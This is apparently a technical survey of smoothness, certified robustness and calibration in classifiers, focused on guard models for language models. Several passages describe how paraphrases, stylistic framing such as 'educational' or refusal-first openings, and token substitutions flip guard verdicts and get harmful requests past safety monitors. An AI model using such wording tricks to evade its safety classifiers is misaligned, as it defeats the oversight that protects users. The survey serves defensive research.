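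Chiron and colleagues argue on these grounds that a network with too low a Lipschitz constant is unavoidably underconfident. This is true of individual inputs, but calibration is a property of averages over many inputs. When a calibrated classifier gives a label a probability of 0.8, the label is correct 80% of the time. If half of all inputs are harmful, a classifier that gives every input 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has L = 0, but it is useless because it cannot separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. A tight bound therefore rules out probabilities that are both sharp and correct, but it does not rule out calibration.

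Rescaling removes the problem if the operator only needs stable labels. Multiplying the scores in the example by about 7.3 turns 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.05 and 0.95. The labels at τ = 0.5 and the certified radii stay the same, but the probability no longer satisfies the bound of L = 2. The problem is therefore unavoidable only when the probability itself has to be smooth, as the fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues requires.

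The best factor for scaling a network's scores after training is a poor guide to the Lipschitz constant to use in training. Chiron and colleagues found that the scores of a trained 1-Lipschitz network worked best when multiplied by about 1.85, far less than the L ≈ 32 that worked best in training. They attribute the difference mainly to accuracy, since the 1-Lipschitz network was wrong more often and its probabilities should therefore be less confident.

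### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

A smooth network may also have to be larger. Bubeck and Sellke consider a model with p parameters that fits n examples, each made up of d numbers. Fitting the examples at all takes about n parameters. Under their law of robustness, the model's Lipschitz constant is then very likely to be at least of the order of

√(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits. With p = n, the constant is about √d. To keep it near 1, the model needs about nd parameters, or d times as many.

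The law makes three assumptions:

- The labels are partly random, and the model's squared error on the training data is below the noise level. In other words, it has memorized some of the noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance that its value at a random input differs from its average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Normal distributions in many dimensions have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of distributions that have it.
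- The parameters aren't astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the model's output only slightly.

The proof works by counting functions. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1, chosen by coin toss. By isoperimetry, a function with a small L is close to its average at nearly all inputs, so it can't often be near both 1 and −1. For at least one of these labels, the chance that the function is near it at a random input is only about exp(−d/L²). To fit all n examples, the function must be near that label about n/2 times, which has a chance of roughly exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) distinguishable functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

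CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. For a model with 1 million parameters, the formula gives a constant of about 12.

These numbers are only rough orders of magnitude. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the law with explicit constants, which Peter didn't try to optimize. For a model with 50,000 parameters that perfectly fits random labels on CIFAR-10, the simple formula gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of √3072 ≈ 55, but the minimum Peter proves is at most 0.055 (with inputs scaled so that c = 1). The law therefore doesn't prove that a smooth network for CIFAR-10 needs 154 million parameters.

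The factor of d also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves two bounds without this assumption, and Peter compares them with the original bound. One is of order √(n/p), with no d, so it no longer requires a large Lipschitz constant once p reaches n. The other is of order n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10. Peter shows that a weaker form of isoperimetry is enough to keep the factor of d if p isn't too large compared with n.

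Real images probably vary in far fewer than d independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke hope the law holds with this smaller intrinsic dimension in place of d. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for handwritten digits and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension were also 40, nd would fall from 154 million to 2 million.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. With an intrinsic dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion, while the largest LipNeXt has 2 billion. They call this comparison highly speculative, and the tenfold range for the dimension makes it hard to see what result would have contradicted the law.

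The law doesn't conflict with the finding that accuracy and smoothness are compatible in principle, because it describes how large a model must be to memorize noise smoothly. A small, smooth model may fit the labels perfectly if they contain no noise. If the labels are noisy, a developer can stop training before the error falls below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping early helped.

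### A version for labels

In place of the Lipschitz constant, von Berg and colleagues use the average distance from an input to the boundary, and they prove a similar law for it. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error that any classifier in its family can achieve on new data, its average distance is at most of the order of

√(p/(nd)).

With p ≈ n, inputs are on average only about 1/√d from the boundary. To keep the average distance from shrinking as d grows, p must again be about nd. The result assumes isoperimetry and a finite family of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. It doesn't assume continuous scores, so it also covers networks whose internal values jump.

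Von Berg and colleagues prove a corresponding law for ordinary networks, whose parameters vary continuously. The law concerns the average of |score|/L, which is the average certified radius when there are two classes.

The requirement of nd parameters depends on some technical conditions on the input space and the classes. Without them, the proved limit on the average distance is only p/(n√d), so the law requires about n√d parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 2.8 million instead of 154 million. (The proof of the stronger limit uses their overly general claim about signed distances, but correcting it changes the limit only by a constant factor.)

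Von Berg and colleagues tested the prediction on networks of different widths, all trained to at least 99% accuracy on their training images. They estimated each image's distance to the boundary by attacking it with changes of up to 2 in Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with width and then levelled off, for both fully connected and convolutional networks. Test accuracy followed the same pattern, though it stayed around 50% for the fully connected networks. The average distance also grew with width in networks with discontinuous units, which were tested on handwritten digits.

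For eight-layer networks on handwritten digits, however, the average distance to the decision boundary at first fell as width increased. Longer training widens margins, and narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99%, while the widest needed two. When every network got seven passes, the distance grew with width as predicted. But on artificial data with a large spread, which weakens isoperimetry, the widest networks were less stable than narrower ones.

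These experiments support the trend but not the threshold of nd. The widest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd (about 154 million), and the curve had already levelled off. The distances are also uncertain, because an attack can miss a closer boundary, which makes the estimate too high, and the cap at 2 makes some estimates too low.

Size alone doesn't make a network robust. Peter cites a proof that one simple type of model, which combines randomly chosen features, stays fragile however many parameters it has.

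### Mixing two classifiers

Instead of making one network both accurate and smooth, a developer can combine two. Bai and colleagues give each class the probability

(1 − α) · g_i(x) + α · h_i(x),

where g_i comes from an accurate but fragile network, h_i comes from a robust one, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Where the robust network is unsure, the accurate one decides.

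The mixture can keep a certificate even if the accurate network is arbitrarily steep. At worst, an attacker makes that network give a wrong class a probability of 1, which contributes 1 − α to the wrong side. The label survives if the robust network's winning class leads every other class by at least (1 − α)/α. If each of the robust network's probabilities has Lipschitz constant L, its lead shrinks by at most 2L per unit of distance. The certified radius is therefore

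r = (lead − (1 − α)/α) / (2L).

Suppose the robust network gives the two classes 0.95 and 0.05, so that its lead is 0.9, and L = 0.5.

| Weight α on the robust network | Lead required | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | none |

This guarantee depends on mixing probabilities rather than scores, because a fragile network's scores have no upper limit and could outweigh any lead. The certificate covers only the label. The mixed probability can still change by up to 1 − α over a tiny distance, so the mixture isn't smooth in the Lipschitz sense.

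In the full method, adaptive smoothing, a third network sets α for each input. It learns to give the robust network more weight when it detects an attack. Bai and colleagues prove that some choice of α makes the mixture right whenever either network is right. However, the proof sets α according to whether the accurate network's label is correct, which nobody knows for a new input.

On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy was 38.72% under a strong set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255. When Bai and colleagues submitted the paper, this was the second-best robustness on RobustBench, a public ranking, and accuracy on unaltered images was ten points higher than that of any listed model. The 38.72% was measured against known attacks and is not certified. The network that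 chooses α is robust to the kinds of attack used in its training, but a new kind might fool it. A developer who also wants a certificate can set a minimum for α above ½, but this gives up some of the gain in accuracy.

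## How smooth are safety classifiers for language models, and can it be guaranteed?

Most results so far concern images, where a small change means a small shift in pixel values. Guard models classify text, and rewording is the change that matters most in practice. Researchers have measured how often rewording a text changes a guard model's verdict. Others have proved guarantees for text classifiers, but only for changes of a few characters or tokens, or for tiny shifts in an embedding.

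### What counts as nearby for a text?

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | Characters inserted, deleted or replaced | Meaning, since one edit turns "not able" into "now able" |
| Token substitutions | Positions where two equally long token sequences differ | Meaning, and any change of length |
| Embedding distance | How far the numbers that represent a text move | Whether any text exists at the new point |
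| Same meaning | Whether two texts mean the same thing | How different they are if they don't |

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, so counting changed tokens comes closer to what the model processes than counting changed characters does. But the two counts can disagree, because a one-letter typo may make the tokenizer split a word differently and so change several tokens. Inserting a word at the start of a text shifts every later token, so comparing the texts position by position shows differences almost everywhere.

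Embedding distance depends on who computes the embedding. Anthony (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, studies paraphrases that fool classifiers of financial news because they stay close to the original in one embedding model but move far in the classifier's own. For a small change v, each embedding moves by roughly a matrix of slopes times v. Call these matrices J_c for the classifier and J_r for the reference model. The worst case is then the largest value of

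‖J_c v‖ / ‖J_r v‖

over all directions v, which is the square root of a quantity called the top generalized eigenvalue. If this ratio is 20, a paraphrase that moves 0.05 in the reference embedding can move 1 in the classifier's. A classifier with Lipschitz constant L in its own embedding may then have a constant as large as 20L in the reference embedding.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) requires a guard model to give a text and all its paraphrases the same label. This requirement uses a relation between texts, sameness of meaning, rather than a distance. If that relation were a strict equivalence, it would divide all texts into separate groups, and a decision boundary could run between groups without splitting any of them. In practice, people and models accept paraphrases that shift the meaning slightly. A long enough chain of these can lead from a harmful request to a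 harmless one, so the label has to change between two neighboring texts in the chain.

### How often does a paraphrase change the verdict?

Pinneri and Louizos tested six open guard models from three families: LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and had a small language model (Qwen 1.5 4B) answer them and paraphrase its answers. The same model then discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Each guard model computed the probability that an answer was safe.

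In one paper's opening example, a guard model assigned "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but assigned "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The threshold was 0.5, so the model labeled the second refusal unsafe.

The table gives the label flip rate, the share of answers for which the classifier labeled at least one paraphrase differently from the original. The columns group the answers by the probability of "safe" that the classifier gave the original.

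| Guard model | Up to 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the middle column are unsurprising, because those answers start close to the boundary. Flips in the first column are more worrying, because each one lets through a text that the model had confidently called unsafe. An answer in this column has a probability of 0.25 or less, so it can only flip if the difference between its two scores changes by at least ln 3 ≈ 1.1, yet between a third and three quarters of these answers flipped. Confidently safe answers almost never flipped.

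These rates overstate how fragile a typical verdict is, because an answer counts as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changes the label. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, about 40% of answers would count as flipped. The first column may also be based on few answers, since several of its figures look like fractions of small numbers, such as 5/14 for 35.7% and 17/32 for 53.1%.

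Some of the flips may be correct, because the paraphrase filter also accepted sentences that differed in meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A very high confidence threshold raised this to 92%, but the filter then found only 7% of the close pairs. It accepted "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", though the first instruction still allows authorized people in.

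A second test avoids this problem because people wrote and checked the paraphrases. With LLaMA Guard 8B, the refusal "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" had an average probability of 0.976 across prompts, close to the original refusal's 0.999. But for one prompt, its probability was 0.988 lower than the original's. A Lipschitz condition concerns the worst case, which here is almost as large as a change in probability can be, even though the average suggests a very smooth classifier.

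### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the models to give all paraphrases of an answer a similar probability. For each set of paraphrases, they compute one target p̂ from the model's own probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and minimize the average distance to it:

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

This requires no human labels, but as a result the training signal doesn't indicate which verdict is right. A model could reach zero loss by giving every text the same probability, so the choice of target matters.

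The target depends on how the probabilities are spread. The method converts each probability to a score difference, ln(p/(1 − p)), and checks whether the distribution has a long tail on one side. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, and the 75th if a few look much less safe. If the spread is roughly even, the target is the 40th percentile, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

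Suppose five paraphrases have probabilities of being safe of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.97. The mean is 0.58, so training towards it would move all five to "safe". Because the two high values form a long upper tail, the target under Pinneri and Louizos's rule is the 25th percentile, 0.35, which would move all five to "unsafe".

In their experiments, using the mean or median did push models towards calling everything safe. Flips became rare, but accuracy fell, and several models stopped confidently calling any answer unsafe. The table shows results with the skew-aware target. Its last column covers paraphrases in four styles absent from the training data: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk.

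| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy on BeaverTails | Flips among confidently safe answers, unseen styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
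| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

The average flip rate fell by 58% in relative terms. This average weights the three confidence groups equally, regardless of how many answers each contains, so it isn't the share of all answers that flipped. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. ShieldGemma became much more consistent but still mislabeled about half of the benchmark, so greater consistency doesn't ensure accuracy.

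On the unseen styles, flips among confidently unsafe answers fell for all six models, in one case from 85% to 27%. But flips among confidently safe answers rose for three of the six. Those flips block harmless text. They are also far more common than in the first test, where the rate never exceeded 0.8%, so style seems to affect these models more than ordinary rewording does. (The groups aren't identical before and after training, because each model sorts the answers by its own probabilities.)

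### Does consistency improve calibration?

Pinneri and Louizos report that consistency and calibration improve together. They measure calibration error by grouping answers with similar probabilities and averaging the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy in each group.

After consistency training, calibration error fell from 0.283 to 0.185 for LLaMA Guard 1B, from 0.256 to 0.183 for LLaMA Guard 8B, and by about a tenth for both ShieldGemma models. It rose for the two Granite Guardian models, which had been the best calibrated, from 0.047 to 0.089 and from 0.087 to 0.127. Training may simply have made the models' predictions less extreme, which helps only if a model is overconfident.

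Pinneri and Louizos also claim the reverse, that better calibration makes labels more consistent. They calibrate with temperature scaling, which rescales the scores without changing any label at a threshold of 0.5. It therefore can't remove any flips, as they note, even though it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle confidence group from 50% to 3%.

The improvement comes from moving answers between groups. Dividing the scores by 5 changes the probabilities of the two refusals from 0.98 and 0.41 to 0.69 and 0.48. This shrinks the gap from 0.57 to 0.21 and moves the first refusal from the "confidently safe" group to the middle one. The guard model still labels one refusal safe and the other unsafe.

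### Do later studies agree?

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026) found much less fragility when it tested guards for AI agents on six kinds of English paraphrase, using a preregistered analysis plan. For every guard, paraphrasing raised the rate of flipped verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points over a placebo condition. For most guards, rewordings with a large edit distance caused no more flips than those with a small one. The exceptions were Gemma 4 26B, whose flip rate rose from 0.6% to 1.6%, and Qwen 3.5 4B, which went from 0.7% to 1.8%.

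Part of the disagreement with Pinneri and Louizos comes from different ways of counting, since an extra 1.4% chance per paraphrase adds up to 13% over ten independent paraphrases. The rest may come from newer models or from the material, since ToxiGen contains many borderline statements about social groups. Even in the later test, polite, wordy phrasing lowered the false alarm rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points and raised that of Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0.

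*Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of image generators, also suggests stability. It translated prompts and then translated them back, and a moderation model gave the original and back-translated versions the same verdict in 98.9% of cases. This comparison was meant to check the translations, so it shows only that neutral rewording usually doesn't change the verdict.

Purposeful rewording has larger effects. *Style Over Substance* (2026) added framing to chatbot replies without changing their content. Presenting a reply as educational moved 34 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts in one direction and only 1 in the other. Opening with a refusal before complying moved 23 in the first direction and none in the other, while a moralizing ending moved 16 in the opposite direction. Random errors would go in both directions about equally often. An attacker who knows which way a framing shifts verdicts can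 use it repeatedly.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that softer wording systematically lowers how harmful a request appears in a model's internal representations, even when the intent is the same. Monitors that use those representations therefore also rate the request as less harmful.

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compared the same messages in plain form, in code-mixed form (switching between languages within a message) and in Tamil. Code-mixing often changed the moderation decision, and Tamil changed it more often. Harmless messages tended to move from "allow" to "review" or "flag". Many hateful messages that the system had wrongly allowed also moved to "review" or "flag", so some of the changes corrected mistakes.

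A language model that acts as a safety judge also takes a written policy or instructions as input, and a guarantee about the judged text alone would not cover changes to that input. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the policy without changing the judged text, which moved 2.9% to 7.4% of items across the pass mark. Different models failed on different items. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used 12 versions of a judge's instructions to evaluate the chatbot DeepSeek V3. The share of replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of this range remained among versions that differed only in surface wording.

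### Guarantees for character edits

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a classifier's output can change for every text within a given distance, including any paraphrases that nobody tested. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute one for Levenshtein distance with their LipsLev method, which multiplies the constants of three stages. It works for small convolutional networks that read one character at a time.

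The network first turns each character into an embedding. Replacing a character changes the embedded text by the distance between two embeddings, and inserting or deleting one changes it by the length of one embedding. The Lipschitz constant of this stage is therefore the largest distance between any two embeddings or the largest length of any embedding, whichever is greater.

A convolution then combines each run of q neighbouring characters, where q is 5 or 10. Changing one character affects q outputs, so the convolution's Lipschitz constant is the sum of q stretching factors, one for each position. Finally, the network adds up its outputs over the whole text and computes the class scores. The Lipschitz constant for the difference between two class scores is the size of the difference between their weights.

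Insertions and deletions change the length of a sequence, so LipsLev measures distances inside the network with a generalized edit distance. Skipping an embedding adds its norm to the total, and matching two embeddings adds the distance between them.

If the product of the three constants is G, the certified radius is the score margin divided by G, rounded down to a whole number of edits. In training, LipsLev divides each stage by its constant so that G is at most 1. A margin of 2.6 then certifies at least two edits.

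On AG-News, a news topic classification task, the most accurate such network classified 74.80% of texts correctly. Its certified robust accuracy was 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried every possible single edit, up to 85,686 variants per text, and the network classified 62.07% of the texts correctly under all of them. LipsLev therefore failed to certify more than a third of the texts that were robust to one edit, but it took 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit.

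The constraint lowered accuracy on a dataset of film reviews. An ordinary network had 87.2% accuracy, but its constant of 129 was too large to certify anything. With G held at 1, accuracy fell to 66.6%, and only 7.2% of reviews were certified against one edit. Another network, trained with a heavy penalty on G, certified 55.7% of reviews but had only 56.2% accuracy, about what a classifier gets by giving every review the same label.

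No one can yet apply the method to a guard model. Guard models are usually transformers, whose standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Their tokenizers would also need a Lipschitz constant, because one edit to the text can change several tokens. Character-level transformers need no tokenizer, but they do poorly on tasks of this kind.

### Guarantees from random token changes

Randomized smoothing avoids these obstacles because it treats the detector as a black box. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply it to language models prompted to detect harmful requests. Gaussian noise makes no sense for tokens, so they randomly replace tokens instead.

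In the simpler version, noise replaces each token by a blank with probability β. Let g(x) be the detector's average output over noisy copies of a request x, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless. The smoothed detector labels x harmful if g(x) is at least τ.

Suppose an attacker substitutes d tokens and turns x into x′. How far can g fall? Chen and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio argument, which also underlies the Gaussian certificate:

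1. For each possible noisy copy, divide its probability of arising from x′ by its probability of arising from x. A copy with a low ratio loses most of its weight after the attack.
2. Assume the worst base detector that fits the known value of g(x). It puts its "harmful" verdicts on the copies with the lowest ratios, until their total probability under x reaches g(x).
3. Add up the probabilities of those same copies under x′. The true g(x′) can't be lower than this sum.

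With blanks, the ratio takes only two values. If noise has blanked all d substituted tokens, which has probability βᵈ, the copy is equally likely to come from x or x′, so its ratio is 1. Every other copy of x still contains a token that x′ doesn't have, so its ratio is 0. Therefore

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ).

Chen and colleagues use β = 0.1 and τ = 0.000046 for attacks anywhere in the request. The table shows what the formula requires with these values.

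| Substituted tokens d | Largest possible fall in g | Value of g(x) needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.900046 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.990046 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.999046 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.999946 |
| 5 | 0.99999 | none is high enough |

A single substitution can lower the smoothed probability g by as much as 0.9, so its guaranteed Lipschitz constant is 0.9 per substitution, only slightly tighter than the constant of 1 that holds for any probability. The certificate works because the threshold τ is so low that g can fall almost to zero without changing the label. When Chen and colleagues raised τ to 0.1 or 0.5 in six test configurations, the average radius dropped to zero.

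The threshold is so low that a request counts as harmful if the detector flags about 1 in 22,000 noisy copies, and an operator would have to run about that many copies to expect to see one flag. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from a chat benchmark, but they note that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. The guarantee covers only harmful requests. A harmless request has no certified radius, because one substitution could raise g by up to 0.9.

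The other version replaces tokens with random words from the vocabulary instead of blanks. Any noisy copy can then arise from any request of the same length, so the certificate is at least as strong for the same g(x). The difference is small when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on 50 harmful requests, with a million noisy copies of each. The table gives the average certified radius in token substitutions.

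| Detector | Blanks | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Estimated limit for a correct detector | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The last row gives the limit set by the meaning of the requests. For example, if removing a harmful action and its target makes a request harmless, two substitutions can change the correct label, so a detector that is always right can have a radius of at most one. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens each request needs to stay harmful and subtracted one. The GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 is nearly as large as the limit in the last row, so better noise or a better detector could increase it only slightly without causing wrong labels.

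The Llama-3-8B detector has a larger reported radius, 6.41, in a restricted setting. This setting fixes the first 10 tokens of a request, appends 20 copies of a padding string, and applies noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the fixed part. The attacker may only substitute tokens in the noisy region, so the result doesn't certify resistance to an added ending of 6 tokens. The radius rises to 11.47 at β = 0.5 and becomes infinite at β = 1, where noise replaces every token after the tenth. No change to those tokens can then affect the detector's verdict, even one that turns a harmless request into a harmful one.

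### Guarantees in embedding space

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certifies small shifts of a text's embeddings instead. The classifier is a safety head, a small model attached to a language model. It reads one embedding u_t at a time and updates a list of numbers:

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t.

Suppose an attacker can shift every coordinate of every embedding by up to δ. Each step multiplies the existing uncertainty in x by at most ‖A‖, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and then adds at most δ‖B‖. After T steps, the uncertainty is at most

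δ‖B‖ · (1 + ‖A‖ + ‖A‖² + … + ‖A‖^(T−1)).

If ‖A‖ is below 1, this sum stays below 1/(1 − ‖A‖) however long the text is. Otherwise, the bound grows without limit as the text gets longer. Thapliyal adds a training penalty whenever ‖A‖ exceeds 1. In a small model for toxic comments, the penalty lowered ‖A‖ from 1.091 to 0.999, which reduces the sum over 64 words from about 2,900 to about 62.

At δ = 0.0001, which is smaller than the shift a typo typically causes, 59% of correctly classified comments had a certificate with the penalty and 41% without it. At δ = 0.001, which is large enough to reach the closest pairs of synonyms, the shares were 26% and 0.3%.

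The proof covers only this linear model, with a state of 8 numbers. Thapliyal also trained a larger, nonlinear head to detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), but that head has no such certificate. Logistic regression on the average embedding of each prompt detected harmful requests at least as well on all three benchmarks.

Logistic regression has a simpler certificate than the contracting head, although Thapliyal argues that the head is still useful because logistic regression can't provide one. If every coordinate of every embedding shifts by at most δ, so does every coordinate of the average embedding, and the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights. This holds for texts of any length.

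How robust the jailbreak head appears to attacks depends heavily on how changes to the input are measured. Small continuous shifts in the embeddings lowered the head's average score only from 3.681 to 3.675, but replacing up to ten tokens got 93% of direct harmful requests past it.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) test regions rather than distances. They put boxes around a classifier's internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts and check whether its last layer labels every point in a box harmful. The lowest score in a box always occurs at a corner, which they can compute directly. All three classifiers they trained labeled at least one point harmless, both with one large box and with a set of smaller ones. The single large box was certain to fail because the classifiers gave some of the toxic texts inside it probabilities of being harmful of 0.07 or less.

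They also modelled the toxic representations as a mix of normal distributions and computed how much of it lies on the harmful side. The share was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. GPT-2 had the highest share although it was the least accurate of the three, partly because it had the lowest threshold. The proofs cover only the last layer, so they don't show which texts end up in these regions.

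### Are the certified distances long enough for a paraphrase?

The two refusals that scored 0.98 and 0.41 are at least 17 character edits apart and share only the words "I cannot". LipsLev certifies one or two edits, Chen and colleagues' detectors certify about two substitutions, and Thapliyal's model certifies shifts smaller than a typo. These guarantees cover a misspelling or a swapped word, but not an ordinary paraphrase.

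Larger radii in the same metrics wouldn't solve the problem. The probability would need a Lipschitz constant below 0.034 per edit to rule out a fall of 0.57 between the two refusals. That constant would also keep the probabilities for "I am now able to help" and "I am not able to help", which are one edit apart, within 0.034 of each other. A few substitutions can also make a harmful request harmless, so a radius large enough to include its paraphrases would include texts that should get the opposite label.

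A guarantee for paraphrases therefore has to limit which changes it allows, as well as how many. Abad Rocamora and colleagues review earlier methods, including some for transformers, that do this with fixed lists of synonyms. These methods can allow every word to be replaced, because each replacement roughly preserves the meaning. But swapping synonyms can't turn one of the two refusals into the other, because their sentence structures differ.

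Until a method covers such changes, the evidence that guard models withstand rewording comes from testing particular paraphrases. Anthony points out that one paraphrase that flips the classification proves a guard model is unstable, but a search that finds none proves stability only if the tested paraphrases cover the neighbourhood closely enough. We could use a Lipschitz constant in the guard model's own embedding to work out how close is enough, because it limits how much the scores can change between tested paraphrases.

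## Should a safety classifier be required to be smooth?

The argument for requiring smoothness is that rewording a harmful request shouldn't get it past the classifier. In tests, guard models flip their verdicts on reworded requests often enough to make this a practical concern. A Lipschitz bound would limit such failures even for wordings that nobody has tested, and operators could use it to work out how far to lower their blocking thresholds. The argument against is that changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and a classifier should then change its verdict.

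### A buffer below the threshold

Suppose the probability of "harmful" has Lipschitz constant L, and the classifier gives a harmful request x a probability of at least τ. If someone turns x into x′, at a distance of at most ε, then

p(x′) ≥ p(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ τ − Lε.

An operator who blocks everything with a probability of at least τ − Lε therefore also blocks x′. With τ = 0.5, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the blocking threshold is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The operator needs only L and a choice of ε, not a list of possible rewordings.

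The buffer becomes useless once Lε reaches τ. With L = 5, the threshold would be 0, which blocks everything. Bounding the scores instead allows a higher threshold, because the sigmoid flattens as the probability moves away from 0.5. If the score difference z has constant 20, the probability's constant can be as large as 5. But a request with p = 0.5 has z = 0, and a move of 0.1 lowers z by at most 2, so the probability stays at or above σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, and the operator can block at 0.12 instead of 0.

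The buffer catches only variants of requests that the classifier already recognizes as harmful. Kezins and colleagues' classifiers gave some toxic texts toxicity probabilities of 0.07 or less, and no sensible buffer would catch those texts.

With the lower threshold, the operator also blocks every harmless request with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Kezins and colleagues lowered thresholds for a different reason, to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set, but their results give an idea of how many harmless requests would be blocked.

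| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic texts blocked (of 100) | Harmless texts blocked (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

With its threshold lowered by 0.35, the buffer that the formula requires for L = 3.5 and ε = 0.1, BERT blocked more than half of the harmless texts. Llama-3.1-8B didn't need a lower threshold, because it gave every toxic text in the test set a score of at least 0.80.

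A smaller L allows a smaller buffer, but it can't entirely prevent harmless texts from being blocked. Whatever L is, the operator has to block every text within ε of one that the classifier scores at τ or above. This blocks few harmless texts if they rarely come that close to harmful ones.

### When one word matters

Text prompts that differ by only a few words often need different labels. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the example "how to kill a Python process?" from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. If we replace "Python process" with a person's name, the correct label changes.

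Some developers now train on such pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers divided their safety policy into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, they generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent. The smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones on average over seven benchmarks. It had the best average F1 score of the open guard models in the comparison, some of which were over 30 times larger.

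*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests the effect of the pairs more directly, though on a language model's own refusals rather than on a guard model. Each pair has a harmless prompt that asks for facts about a named event or institution and a harmful one that asks the model to argue for a position. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced refusals of harmless prompts, while refusals of the targeted prompts stayed high.

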